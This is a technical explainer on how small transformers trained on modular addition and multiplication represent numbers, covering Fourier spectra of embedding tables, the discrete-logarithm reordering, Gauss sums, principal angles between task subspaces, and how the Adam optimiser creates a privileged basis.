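# Task-specific circuits in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic

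## Modular arithmetic, small transformers and Fourier components

In modular arithmetic, counting wraps round to zero at a fixed number, the modulus (p). A clock face works this way with p = 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. With p = 97, the sum of 60 and 50 is 13.

Since about 2022, modular addition has been a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute. For a modulus p, the task has exactly p² possible inputs and no noise, and mathematicians understand its structure completely. A very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn it. It can also learn several operations together, such as addition, subtraction and multiplication, but whether it then uses shared or separate machinery for them is an open question. Addition alone is the natural starting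 point because researchers understand it best.

### The usual network

Most experiments use nearly the same design. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes a typical version for p = 97. The network begins with a token embedding, a learned table that gives each number from 0 to 96 a vector of 128 entries. Each column of the table is called an embedding dimension. The table holds 97 × 128 = 12,416 of the network's roughly 290,000 learned values. A second, tiny table marks which number came first.

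Two transformer layers follow. Each has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward step, in which several hundred units (neurons) each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. The output layer produces 97 scores, one per possible answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the answer with the highest score.

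Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a slightly different network, with p = 113, one layer, four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and 512 neurons. They also put an equals sign after the two input numbers and read the answer at that position. A second layer adds about 200,000 parameters at p = 97, according to counts in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026). Nanda and colleagues still found variants of one algorithm in networks of both depths and at moduli of 53, 109 and 113, although their description fitted the two-layer networks less closely.

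### Grokking and weight decay

Experimenters train the network on some of the p² pairs and test it on the rest. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs. Their network had memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after roughly 10,000 passes. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed jump in test accuracy in 2022 and named it grokking.

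The usual explanation involves weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that large weights survive only where they keep reducing the error. A general method for addition can work with smaller weights than a memorised list of answers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the general method grew between passes 1,400 and 9,400, with no visible effect on test accuracy. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped during the removal. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes much the same process as a competition between two solutions that differ in how efficiently they use weight.

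Whether grokking requires weight decay depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues' transformers never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. But in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) observed grokking in a two-layer network without attention, trained with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regularisation. Adding regularisation made the network grok faster and with less data.

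The choice of regulariser also affects the trained embedding table, and the clean spectra reported in this literature are partly a product of weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, their networks still learned addition, but the embeddings lacked the clean pattern described in the next paragraphs. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the networks did not grok.

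### The Fourier transform of an embedding table

Take one column of the table and plot its 97 entries against the numbers 0 to 96. Before training the plot is noise. After training on addition it is close to a mixture of a few regular waves, and the discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each wave it contains. For a column with entries w(0), …, w(96), and for each whole-number frequency k from 1 to 48, one computes two sums over n = 0, …, 96:

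A(k) = Σ w(n) cos(2πkn/97)

B(k) = Σ w(n) sin(2πkn/97)

The frequency k is the number of full waves that fit between 0 and 97, and √(A(k)² + B(k)²) is the strength of that frequency in the column. The column's average, the 48 values of A(k) and the 48 values of B(k) give 1 + 48 + 48 = 97 values, enough to rebuild the column exactly. Frequencies above 48 are redundant because, at whole numbers, the waves for k and 97 − k are the same up to a sign.

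For each frequency, squaring the strengths in all 128 columns, adding them and taking the square root gives one value for the whole table. These values form the additive spectrum, so called because it takes the numbers in their usual order. Multiplication shows its pattern only once the numbers are reordered, which is the subject of *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). Nanda and colleagues' network used p = 113, which gives 56 possible frequencies, but only six had more than negligible strength in the embedding. Later layers made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

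Each frequency needs a sine as well as a cosine because pairs of numbers share the same cosine. For example, 94 is −3 modulo 97, so 3 and 94 have the same cosine at any frequency, but their sines have opposite signs. Together, the two values place every number at its own point on a circle. One frequency therefore takes up two directions in the 128-dimensional embedding space, with the numbers' vectors varying as a cosine along one and as a sine along the other.

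Each of these directions can be a combination of all 128 embedding dimensions, and ordinary training does nothing to confine a frequency to two dimensions of its own. Five frequencies need only ten directions, but they may appear in every embedding dimension.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the trained weights how the network uses these circles. For one key frequency k, the embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p. This amounts to giving each number an angle. With p = 97 and k = 1, the number 60 is at 222.7 degrees and 50 is at 185.6 degrees.

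The attention and feed-forward steps then add the angles, by way of two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, the angles add up to 408.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 48.2 degrees, the position of 13. A full turn returns to the same point on the circle, so no separate step is needed to subtract 97.

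The products are the hard part, because a layer that only adds and scales its inputs cannot multiply them together. Attention can, because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads in Nanda and colleagues' network formed products in this way, each mainly at a single frequency, while the other two mostly amplified the embedding. The neurons' nonlinearity produced the remaining products.

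The output layer compares the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store in its output weights, so adding and scaling are enough. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c. Finally the network adds these values over its key frequencies, each with its own weight α(k), so that the score of answer c is approximately

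Σ α(k) cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong one. With p = 97 and k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores cos(2π/97) = 0.998, a margin of about 0.002. Any other single frequency gives the same margin. Because 97 is prime, the multiples of any nonzero k run through all the residues, so some wrong answer always lands one step from the right one on the circle. With k = 22, it is the answer 22 places away. Adding frequencies widens the margin because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another. The frequencies below are illustrative, equally weighted, and not taken from a trained network.

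| Frequencies used | Score of the right answer | Highest score of a wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 (1 place away) | 0.002 |
| 1 and 22 | 2 | 1.801 (4 or 9 places away) | 0.199 |
| 1, 6 and 22 | 3 | 2.069 (1 place away) | 0.931 |

A network could in principle use only one frequency and scale up all its scores. For softmax to make the right answer a hundred times as probable as its closest rival, the right answer's score must be about 4.6 higher. That takes a scaling factor of roughly 2,200 with one frequency and about 5 with three. Large factors mean large weights, which weight decay penalises, and this is probably part of why trained networks settle on a handful of frequencies. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency can score low at another. Among the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found at p = 113, frequency 14 gives the answer 8 places off a score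 of 0.998, while frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990.

Nanda and colleagues tested their interpretation by ablation, which means removing part of a trained network and measuring how its performance changes. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores raised the error substantially. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%, so the remainder was, if anything, noise. They also trained four more networks from different random starting points. Each network used a different set of three or four key frequencies, and deleting those frequencies or everything else had the same effects as before.

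For addition alone, this is strong evidence because the weights and the interventions point to the same algorithm. But the ablations acted on neurons and output scores, so they don't show which embedding dimensions carry which frequency.

The whole chain is a circuit, the part of a network's computation that produces a given behaviour. The addition circuit consists of the key frequencies in the embedding, the attention heads and neurons that form the products, and the output weights that compare the result with each candidate answer. Because it runs through every layer, two circuits can, for example, use separate neurons but overlap in the embedding table.

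### One frequency per neuron

The neurons in the feed-forward step are fairly well sorted by frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons responded to the inputs mainly at a single frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied the same sorting in a simpler network with p = 23, 512 neurons and no attention, where they could follow every weight.

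After training, each neuron's input weights followed a single cosine over the numbers, α cos(2πkn/p + φ), where the phase φ sets the wave's horizontal shift. Its output weights followed a cosine with the same frequency and exactly twice the phase. The phases of neurons that shared a frequency were evenly spaced around the circle, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

The even spread of phases has a job to do. If the neurons apply a squaring function, which He and colleagues use as a tractable stand-in for the usual one, then a single neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

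cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the useful one from the addition algorithm. The other two are errors that depend on φ. In a sum over neurons with evenly spread phases, the errors cancel and the useful term adds up. He and colleagues liken this to a majority vote.

The factor in front of the brackets does not depend on φ, so it remains after the sum and creates false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b. The web version of the work, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives the scores for 3 + 7 modulo 23 in a fully balanced network. The right answer, 10, scores 10.5 units, the answers 6 and 14 score 4.75 each, and everything else scores −1. The false peaks are large but too small to change the prediction.

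The frequency a neuron learns depends on its random starting weights. He and colleagues show that the frequencies inside a neuron compete as they grow, and that one with a large initial size and well-matched phases outgrows the rest. This fits the finding that each of Nanda and colleagues' networks had its own set of key frequencies. In a comparison of two tasks, the particular frequencies should therefore vary from run to run.

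These results may not all apply to transformers, because the proofs assume small starting weights and most of the experiments trained on all 529 pairs without weight decay. In particular, these networks used every available frequency, while the transformers used a few out of 56.

Other work also supports the sorting itself. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives it from a separate theory and observes it in a small network with p = 20. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends it to other commutative groups (a group is a set with an invertible operation, such as the residues under addition). However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a one-neuron network trained on the full table without weight decay need not settle on a single frequency. One frequency per neuron is thus a common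 outcome in wide networks, but training does not guarantee it.

### Training on several operations at once

A network that handles more than one operation needs a way to separate their answers, because the pair (3, 7) has a different correct answer under addition than under multiplication. Researchers provide this in two ways.

One approach is to include the operation in the input. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) describes the original grokking experiments as writing each example as an equation, with a token for the operation between the two numbers. Those experiments trained each network on a single operation, so the token carried no information. It becomes useful when the training data mix several operations, as in the mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication that *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports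 using. With this token, the layers after the embedding can process the same two numbers differently for each operation.

The other way is to use a shared trunk, where all tasks have the same embedding and transformer layers but each task has its own output layer. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) trains such a network on x + y, x · y and x² + y² modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 pairs for training and three output layers of 97 scores each. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) uses the same arrangement, and also a version with only addition and multiplication. The trunk receives only the two numbers, so its internal state for the pair (3, 7) is the same for every output layer. That state has to contain both the sum and the product, or the information needed to compute them.

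The two set-ups therefore test separation differently. In a shared trunk, separate circuits have to coexist in the same state. With an operation token, they could also use the same neurons on different inputs. But both set-ups look up numbers in a single embedding table whatever the operation, so that table has to hold the Fourier components each operation needs. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) removes this constraint for addition in several artificial "languages" by giving each language its own number tokens and sharing only the transformer layers.

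## Why addition and multiplication need different Fourier components

A network that has the waves for addition also has the waves for subtraction. On the circle, a − b stands at the angle of a minus the angle of b, and the two school identities change only in their signs:

cos(w(a−b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) + sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a−b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) − cos(wa) sin(wb)

At k = 1, the angles for 60 and 50 modulo 97 differ by 37.1 degrees, which is the angle for 10. Subtracting b is the same as adding −b, which is also a residue, so addition and subtraction belong to the same group. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani treat them this way in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*. The later layers must still distinguish the two operations, because a − b and b − a differ, but they can start from the same cosines and sines.

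Experiments at p = 97 in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* fit this explanation. Networks trained on subtraction alone ended with a few strong frequencies in the embedding, as addition networks do. New layers trained on subtraction grokked sooner when they used an addition network's frozen embedding table, and transfer from subtraction to addition also worked. Frozen tables from multiplication hindered both addition and subtraction, and frozen tables from addition or subtraction hindered multiplication.

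On the circle used for addition, adding 5 turns every number by the same angle, but multiplying by 5 moves 1 by four places and 2 by eight. For a fixed b, the wave cos(2πk·ab/p) has frequency kb as a function of a. The frequency needed therefore depends on b, and the values of b from 1 to 96 together require every frequency. A table with five frequencies would contain the right wave for only 10 of those 96 values.

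In the same experiments, networks could also learn each of the three operations with a frozen random table, so "need" is a little too strong. The waves emerge when the table is trained.

### The discrete logarithm

Multiplication becomes a rotation once the numbers stand in a different order. Take p = 7 and keep multiplying by 3, starting from 1. The results are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Every nonzero number appears once, which makes 3 a generator. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power to which one has to raise 3 to reach it:

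| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply two numbers, one adds their logarithms. For example, 4 × 5 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7. The base-3 logarithms of 4 and 5 add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3 is the logarithm of 6. The logarithms wrap round at 6 because 3⁶ is 1 modulo 7.

The same construction works for every prime p. Multiplying the nonzero residues modulo p has the same structure as adding the numbers 0 to p − 2 modulo p − 1. Most primes have several generators, but switching between them only renames the frequencies. With a composite modulus, some nonzero numbers have no logarithm.

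A network can use this without calculating any logarithms. Its embedding table has a separate row for every number, and nothing in an untrained network marks 5 as the neighbour of 6, so training can give each number whatever angle suits the task. For such a network, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113 is the same problem as adding modulo 112 with the labels shuffled.

The later layers should therefore be interchangeable even though the tables are not, and the transfer experiments support this. A network learned multiplication faster when it reused an addition network's frozen transformer layers and only a new embedding and output layer were trained. Layers from a multiplication network likewise helped with addition. The layers apparently add angles in both cases, whichever numbers the angles stand for. The conflict arises when a network uses one table for both tasks, because the table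 has to hold the numbers in two orders.

Zero needs separate treatment. It has no logarithm, because no power of 3 is a multiple of 7, and multiplying by it cannot be a rotation, because 0 × b is 0 for every b. Number theorists set their multiplicative waves to 0 at zero, as in NIST's *Dirichlet Characters*, but that convention does not give a network the right answer, so the network has to detect zero in some other way. At p = 97, zero occurs in 193 of the 9,409 input pairs, about 2%.

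The multiplicative spectrum is the Fourier transform of the reordered table. For p = 97, where 5 is a generator, one takes a column's entries in the order w(1), w(5), w(5²), …, w(5⁹⁵), with the powers modulo 97, and computes for each frequency k from 1 to 48, over m = 0, …, 95:

A(k) = Σ w(5ᵐ) cos(2πkm/96)

B(k) = Σ w(5ᵐ) sin(2πkm/96)

The strength √(A(k)² + B(k)²) and the sum over columns are computed as in the additive spectrum. At frequency 48, the sine is always zero and the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so this frequency takes up one direction in the embedding space instead of the usual two.

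### The Discrete-Log Clock

Before 2026, multiplication looked much less orderly than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* concluded from additive Fourier spectra that multiplication uses all frequencies equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a single-author ICML 2026 workshop paper, repeated the analysis with the numbers ordered by discrete logarithm.

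The study used the same one-layer network and training settings as Nanda and colleagues and changed only the task, to multiplication modulo 113. It excluded zero, so the inputs were the 12,544 pairs of numbers from 1 to 112, and 30% of these were used for training. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 500 passes. It grokked between passes 9,000 and 14,000 and then answered every test pair correctly.

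| Measure | Usual order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its main frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates. A key frequency is one with more than five times the median strength. Energy means squared strength. Both columns describe the same trained weights. The embedding spectrum is nearly flat in the usual order, but four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) stand out in logarithmic order.

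The study infers that the network runs the addition algorithm on logarithms, which gives candidate answer c a score of approximately

Σ α(k) cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/112).

The study's plots of neuron activity support this reading. With all pairs (a, b) in logarithmic order, they show diagonal stripes, the pattern of a quantity that depends on log a + log b. In the usual order, they look irregular.

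Because 112 is not prime, some of the four frequencies give several numbers the same angle, which cannot happen in addition modulo a prime. Frequency 56 has only two values and separates the squares modulo 113 from the other numbers. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 give c and −c the same angle, because the logarithms of c and −c differ by 56 and an even frequency completes a whole number of turns over that distance. Only frequency 47 separates c from −c, such as 10 from 103. If the other components are negligible, deleting frequency 47 should leave the network unable to distinguish the right answer from its negative.

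The study reports neither this deletion nor any other ablation. Its evidence for multiplication is therefore weaker than Nanda and colleagues' evidence for addition, which includes interventions as well as patterns in the weights. The study shows convincingly which waves the embedding and the neurons contain. It is plausible that the output depends on these waves in the proposed way, but this is less well tested.

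The detailed results also come from one network. Follow-up experiments at ten primes from 59 to 113 found sparse multiplicative spectra with four to seven key frequencies. At p = 113, about 80% of random seeds produced the same mechanism, with Gini coefficients between 0.45 and 0.61 and different key frequencies from run to run. The follow-up results appear only in the conclusion, without a table. The paper does not report the number of seeds or what the other 20% of networks learned.

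A smaller flaw in the comparison is that, with zero left out, the study computed its additive spectrum using waves of period 112, although addition modulo 113 has period 113. The result is flat with either period, as one can show without training a network.

### Why the wrong order gives a flat spectrum

A small example already shows the effect. Modulo 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose that a column of the table has the entry 1 for the squares, −1 for 3, 5 and 6, and 0 for zero. In logarithmic order the nonzero entries are

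1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1,

a perfect wave with a single frequency. In the usual order they are

1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1,

and the additive transform gives frequencies 1, 2 and 3 exactly the same strength, 2.65, which is √7.

The general calculation is shorter if one combines the cosine and the sine into a complex number, e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ. The additive wave of frequency j is then ψ(n) = e^(2πijn/p), and the multiplicative wave of frequency k is χ(n) = e^(2πik·log(n)/(p−1)), with χ(0) = 0. Number theorists call both of them characters. To measure how much of one wave the other contains, one multiplies their values at every number and adds up the products:

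G = Σ χ(n) ψ(n), for n = 1, …, p − 1.

This is a Gauss sum. *Gauss sums and harmonic analysis* (Garrett, 2015) describes such sums as reflecting the interaction of addition and multiplication. When neither wave is constant, the size of G is exactly √p, or about 9.85 for p = 97, compared with a maximum of p − 1 = 96 if the waves matched perfectly. The textbook chapter *Primitive characters and Gauss sums* (2010) proves the √p result, which is a standard theorem.

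All the values have size 1, so the squared size of G is a double sum over nonzero a and b:

|G|² = Σ Σ [χ(a)/χ(b)] · [ψ(a)/ψ(b)].

Now write a as bc. The multiplicative part becomes χ(c), because χ turns multiplication of numbers into addition of angles. The additive part becomes ψ(bc − b), so that

|G|² = Σ χ(c) · [Σ ψ(b(c − 1))],

where the outer sum runs over c and the inner one over b. When c = 1, every term of the inner sum is 1 and the total is p − 1. For any other c, the inner sum runs through all the points of the additive circle except the starting point. All p points together would cancel to 0, so without the starting point they give −1. The values of χ(c) also add up to 0 over all nonzero c. Since χ(1) = 1, the remaining ones add up to −1. The result is (p − 1) + (−1)(−1) = p.

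The share of an additive wave's energy that falls on one multiplicative wave follows directly. Over the nonzero numbers, each wave has energy p − 1, so the share is |G|²/(p − 1)², that is

p/(p − 1)².

For p = 97, each of the 95 nonconstant multiplicative waves has the same share, 97/9,216 or 1.05%, and the constant wave has the remaining 1/9,216. A sharp peak in the additive spectrum therefore becomes a nearly flat line in the multiplicative one. A plotted spectrum combines the waves k and 96 − k into a single frequency, so it shows 2.1% at each frequency from 1 to 47 and 1.05% at frequency 48.

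In the other direction, a multiplicative wave spreads its energy exactly evenly, with 1/48 in each of the 48 additive frequencies. *Primitive characters and Gauss sums* derives the matching formula, which writes any nonconstant multiplicative wave as a sum of all the nonconstant additive waves with coefficients of equal size. In a trained network, several multiplicative waves share a column, and their contributions can add or cancel differently at each additive frequency, so a measured spectrum is only roughly flat.

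The calculation may also explain an older result in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, which found that cosines outweighed sines at all frequencies in multiplication networks. A multiplicative wave of even frequency has the same value at n and −n, so with the numbers in their usual order it consists entirely of cosines, while a wave of odd frequency consists entirely of sines. A network with more energy at even frequencies would therefore show a cosine bias across the whole additive spectrum. Three of the four key frequencies in *The Discrete-Log Clock* are even.

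A spectrum computed with the inputs in the wrong order can therefore hide a task's circuit completely. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* found a similar contrast in the weight changes during training, where switching to logarithmic order sharpened the pattern for multiplication and blurred the one for addition. If a network has learned both tasks, the spectrum in each order should show peaks from one task above a flat background from the other.

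That background can interfere with the analysis even in the right order. Suppose that half the energy of a table at p = 97 belongs to addition, spread evenly over five frequencies, and half to multiplication. In the additive spectrum, each addition peak has about 11% of the energy and every other frequency has about 1%. Strength is the square root of energy, so the peaks are only 3.3 times as strong as the background. *The Discrete-Log Clock* used a threshold of five times the median, so its method would find no key frequencies here.

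Treating the background as noise would be a worse mistake. Keeping only the five addition frequencies in the table would remove about 90% of each multiplicative wave's energy.

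## What it means to split embedding dimensions between tasks

Both spectra sum the strengths across all 128 columns of the embedding table, so peaks in both orders show that the table holds both tasks' waves, but not how those waves are arranged among the columns.

Two tasks may use the same components, as addition and subtraction do. Tasks with different components may occupy separate blocks of dimensions, such as columns 1 to 64 for addition and columns 65 to 128 for multiplication. They may also occupy separate subspaces that do not align with the columns. A subspace consists of all the combinations of a few directions, and the addition directions can be perpendicular to the multiplication directions even if every direction has nonzero entries in all 128 columns. The subspaces may also overlap, so that some addition directions coincide with multiplication directions or are at least not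 perpendicular to them.

| Arrangement | Peaks in the whole table | Peaks in a single column | Angles between the tasks' subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same components | One order | One order, for both tasks | All 0° |
| Separate dimension blocks | Both orders | One order | All 90° |
| Tilted subspaces | Both orders | Both orders, in at least some columns | All 90° |
| Overlapping subspaces | Both orders | Both orders, in at least some columns | Some below 90° |

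To fill in the third column of this table, one computes the share of each embedding dimension's energy at the addition frequencies, with the numbers in their usual order, and the share at the multiplication frequencies, with the numbers in logarithmic order. With five multiplication frequencies, a dimension that serves only addition will still have a multiplication share of about 10%, because each additive wave leaves about 2% of its energy at every multiplicative frequency.

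Tasks are entangled if their Fourier components lie in the same embedding dimensions. This is true of both the tilted and the overlapping arrangement. Dalal and colleagues found that trained networks entangle addition and multiplication, which is therefore compatible with either arrangement.

### Rotating a four-column table

Take a table with only four columns, for p = 97, and give each task one frequency. The row for a nonzero number n is

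(cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ), with θ = 2πn/97 and φ = 2π log(n)/96.

Embedding columns 1 and 2 are for addition, and columns 3 and 4 are for multiplication. For the number 36, the addition angle θ is 133.6 degrees. The base-5 discrete logarithm of 36 modulo 97 is 16, so the multiplication angle φ is 60 degrees.

Now rotate the table by 45 degrees, mixing column 1 with column 3 and column 2 with column 4:

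| Column | Before | Entry for 36 | After | Entry for 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos θ | −0.690 | (cos θ + cos φ)/√2 | −0.134 |
| 2 | sin θ | 0.724 | (sin θ + sin φ)/√2 | 1.124 |
| 3 | cos φ | 0.500 | (cos φ − cos θ)/√2 | 0.841 |
| 4 | sin φ | 0.866 | (sin φ − sin θ)/√2 | 0.100 |

Every column is now an equal mixture of one addition wave and one multiplication wave, so the tasks have gone from fully separate to fully mixed by the column measure.

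Suppose that a unit in the next layer needs cos θ. With the original table, it uses the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and receives −0.690. With the rotated table, it can use the weights (1/√2, 0, −1/√2, 0) and receives (−0.134 − 0.841)/√2, which is again −0.690. The same correction works for every weight. If R is the rotation, x a row of the table written as a column vector, and W the weights that read it, then replacing x by Rx and W by WRᵀ gives

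(WRᵀ)(Rx) = W(RᵀR)x = Wx,

because RᵀR is the identity for any rotation. Layers that add something to the vector need their output weights multiplied by R. After these changes, all attention weights, neuron activations and output scores are the same as before, and so are the network's answers for 36 + 50 and 36 × 50. Mixed coordinates therefore do not prove mixed circuits.

The rotation does matter to an experimenter who deletes columns. Setting columns 1 and 2 of the rotated table to zero harms both tasks. For example, the unit that should receive cos θ instead receives (cos θ − cos φ)/2, which is half the addition signal minus half the multiplication signal. Removing the plane spanned by (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) eliminates addition and leaves multiplication intact. Dalal and colleagues note that entanglement makes targeted interventions harder. For tilted subspaces, this is a problem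 only if the intervention acts on single columns.

### Measuring the angles

The directions come from the Fourier sums. For a given addition frequency k, the 128 values of A(k), one per column, form a vector along which the embedding varies as a cosine. The values of B(k) form the corresponding vector for the sine. The vectors for the other task come from the table in logarithmic order. Each task's subspace is the span of the vectors for all its key frequencies.

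One then replaces each set of vectors with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, and writes them as the columns of two matrices, Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two planes in three-dimensional space that share one line and have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees.

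Rotating the whole table leaves these angles unchanged, because the two rotations cancel in (RQ₁)ᵀ(RQ₂). In the four-column example, both angles are 90 degrees before and after the rotation.

A single score is often more convenient. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) averages the squared cosines of the principal angles, which gives 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller. Random subspaces also score above 0, with an expected score equal to the dimension of the larger one divided by the width of the space. Two random 14-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional embedding therefore score about 0.11, and the smallest of their 14 principal angles is typically about 54 degrees. Chance alone can thus produce an angle that looks like substantial overlap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which measures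 overlap between tasks in the language model Llama, accounts for this by comparing its results with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces.

A second error is specific to addition and multiplication, because each set of Fourier sums includes a small contribution from the other task. Suppose that a table at p = 97 contains one addition frequency and one multiplication frequency (any from 1 to 47) of equal strength, in perpendicular planes. Both principal angles should be 90 degrees, but computing the two sets of sums separately gives 90 and 67 degrees. Fitting both sets of waves to the table in one regression removes this error. Shai and colleagues use a joint regression of this kind for their own data.

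They also compare dimensions. If two subspaces share no direction, the dimension of their combined span is the sum of their dimensions. Their appendix wrongly treats additive dimensions as equivalent to perpendicular subspaces, since two lines 10 degrees apart share no direction and span a plane. The count they use in practice is the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance, which is more sensitive to the angle. For two lines of equal variance, that count drops to one when the angle is below about 26 degrees, but it is still two at 60 degrees.

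If an addition direction and a multiplication direction meet at an angle α, a later layer can still read one without any of the other, but it needs weights 1/sin α times as large as it would if the directions were perpendicular. The factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees, so weight decay should discourage very small angles and hardly affect moderate ones. Moderate overlap still complicates ablation, because deleting the addition direction at 60 degrees also removes a quarter of the energy along the multiplication direction. At 0 degrees, both waves lie on one line and no linear read-out can separate them.

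### What breaks the rotational freedom

If nothing in the network or its training distinguished one set of axes from another, we would not expect the tasks to line up with the columns. Researchers call a set of axes that is distinguished in this way a privileged basis. Most work on privileged bases concerns the residual stream of language models, the vector that starts as the embedding and has each layer's output added to it.

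Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation argument on a language model with 200 million parameters. They rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the loss barely changed. To make the rotation exact, they had first altered the model's layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before a layer reads it. Standard layer normalisation depends on the axes because it subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor.

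Yet the coordinates of the trained model were not interchangeable. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. Elhage and colleagues summarised this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. A vector whose features point in random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's vectors had a much higher kurtosis, and a random rotation lowered it to almost exactly 3. High kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, though a value of 3 does not rule one out.

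Elhage and colleagues altered layer normalisation, but the outliers remained. Further experiments provided evidence against rounding errors as the cause. This left the optimiser as the most likely cause, though they called this conclusion provisional.

Nearly all these networks train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have gradients 3 and 1, plain gradient descent moves the first three times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If the axes are rotated so that the whole gradient lies along the first axis, Adam steps along that axis, which is a different direction from before. Gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

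Direct comparisons support the suspicion. Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with gradient descent, and reported the results in a forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. The kurtosis ended more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam but stayed close to that value with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent in *From Attention to Activation*. Their outliers also disappeared with a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages in rotated coordinates.

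The closest test on modular addition is in a single-author preprint. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47. The two members of each pair started out computing the same function, but one had rotated weights inside its attention heads. With gradient descent, they kept computing the same function apart from rounding errors. With Adam, their outputs differed after one step, by about 10,000 times as much as in a control pair with tiny random differences. By the end of training, the weights that determine what each head attends to differed by 56%. The result shows that the choice of axes matters when training with Adam on this task, but not how it affects the embedding table, because Singh rotated only weights inside the attention heads.

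A penalty on the absolute values of the weights also favours particular axes. The vector (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when a network's components line up with the axes. Ordinary weight decay does not favour any axes, because it depends on the sum of squared weights, which a rotation preserves.

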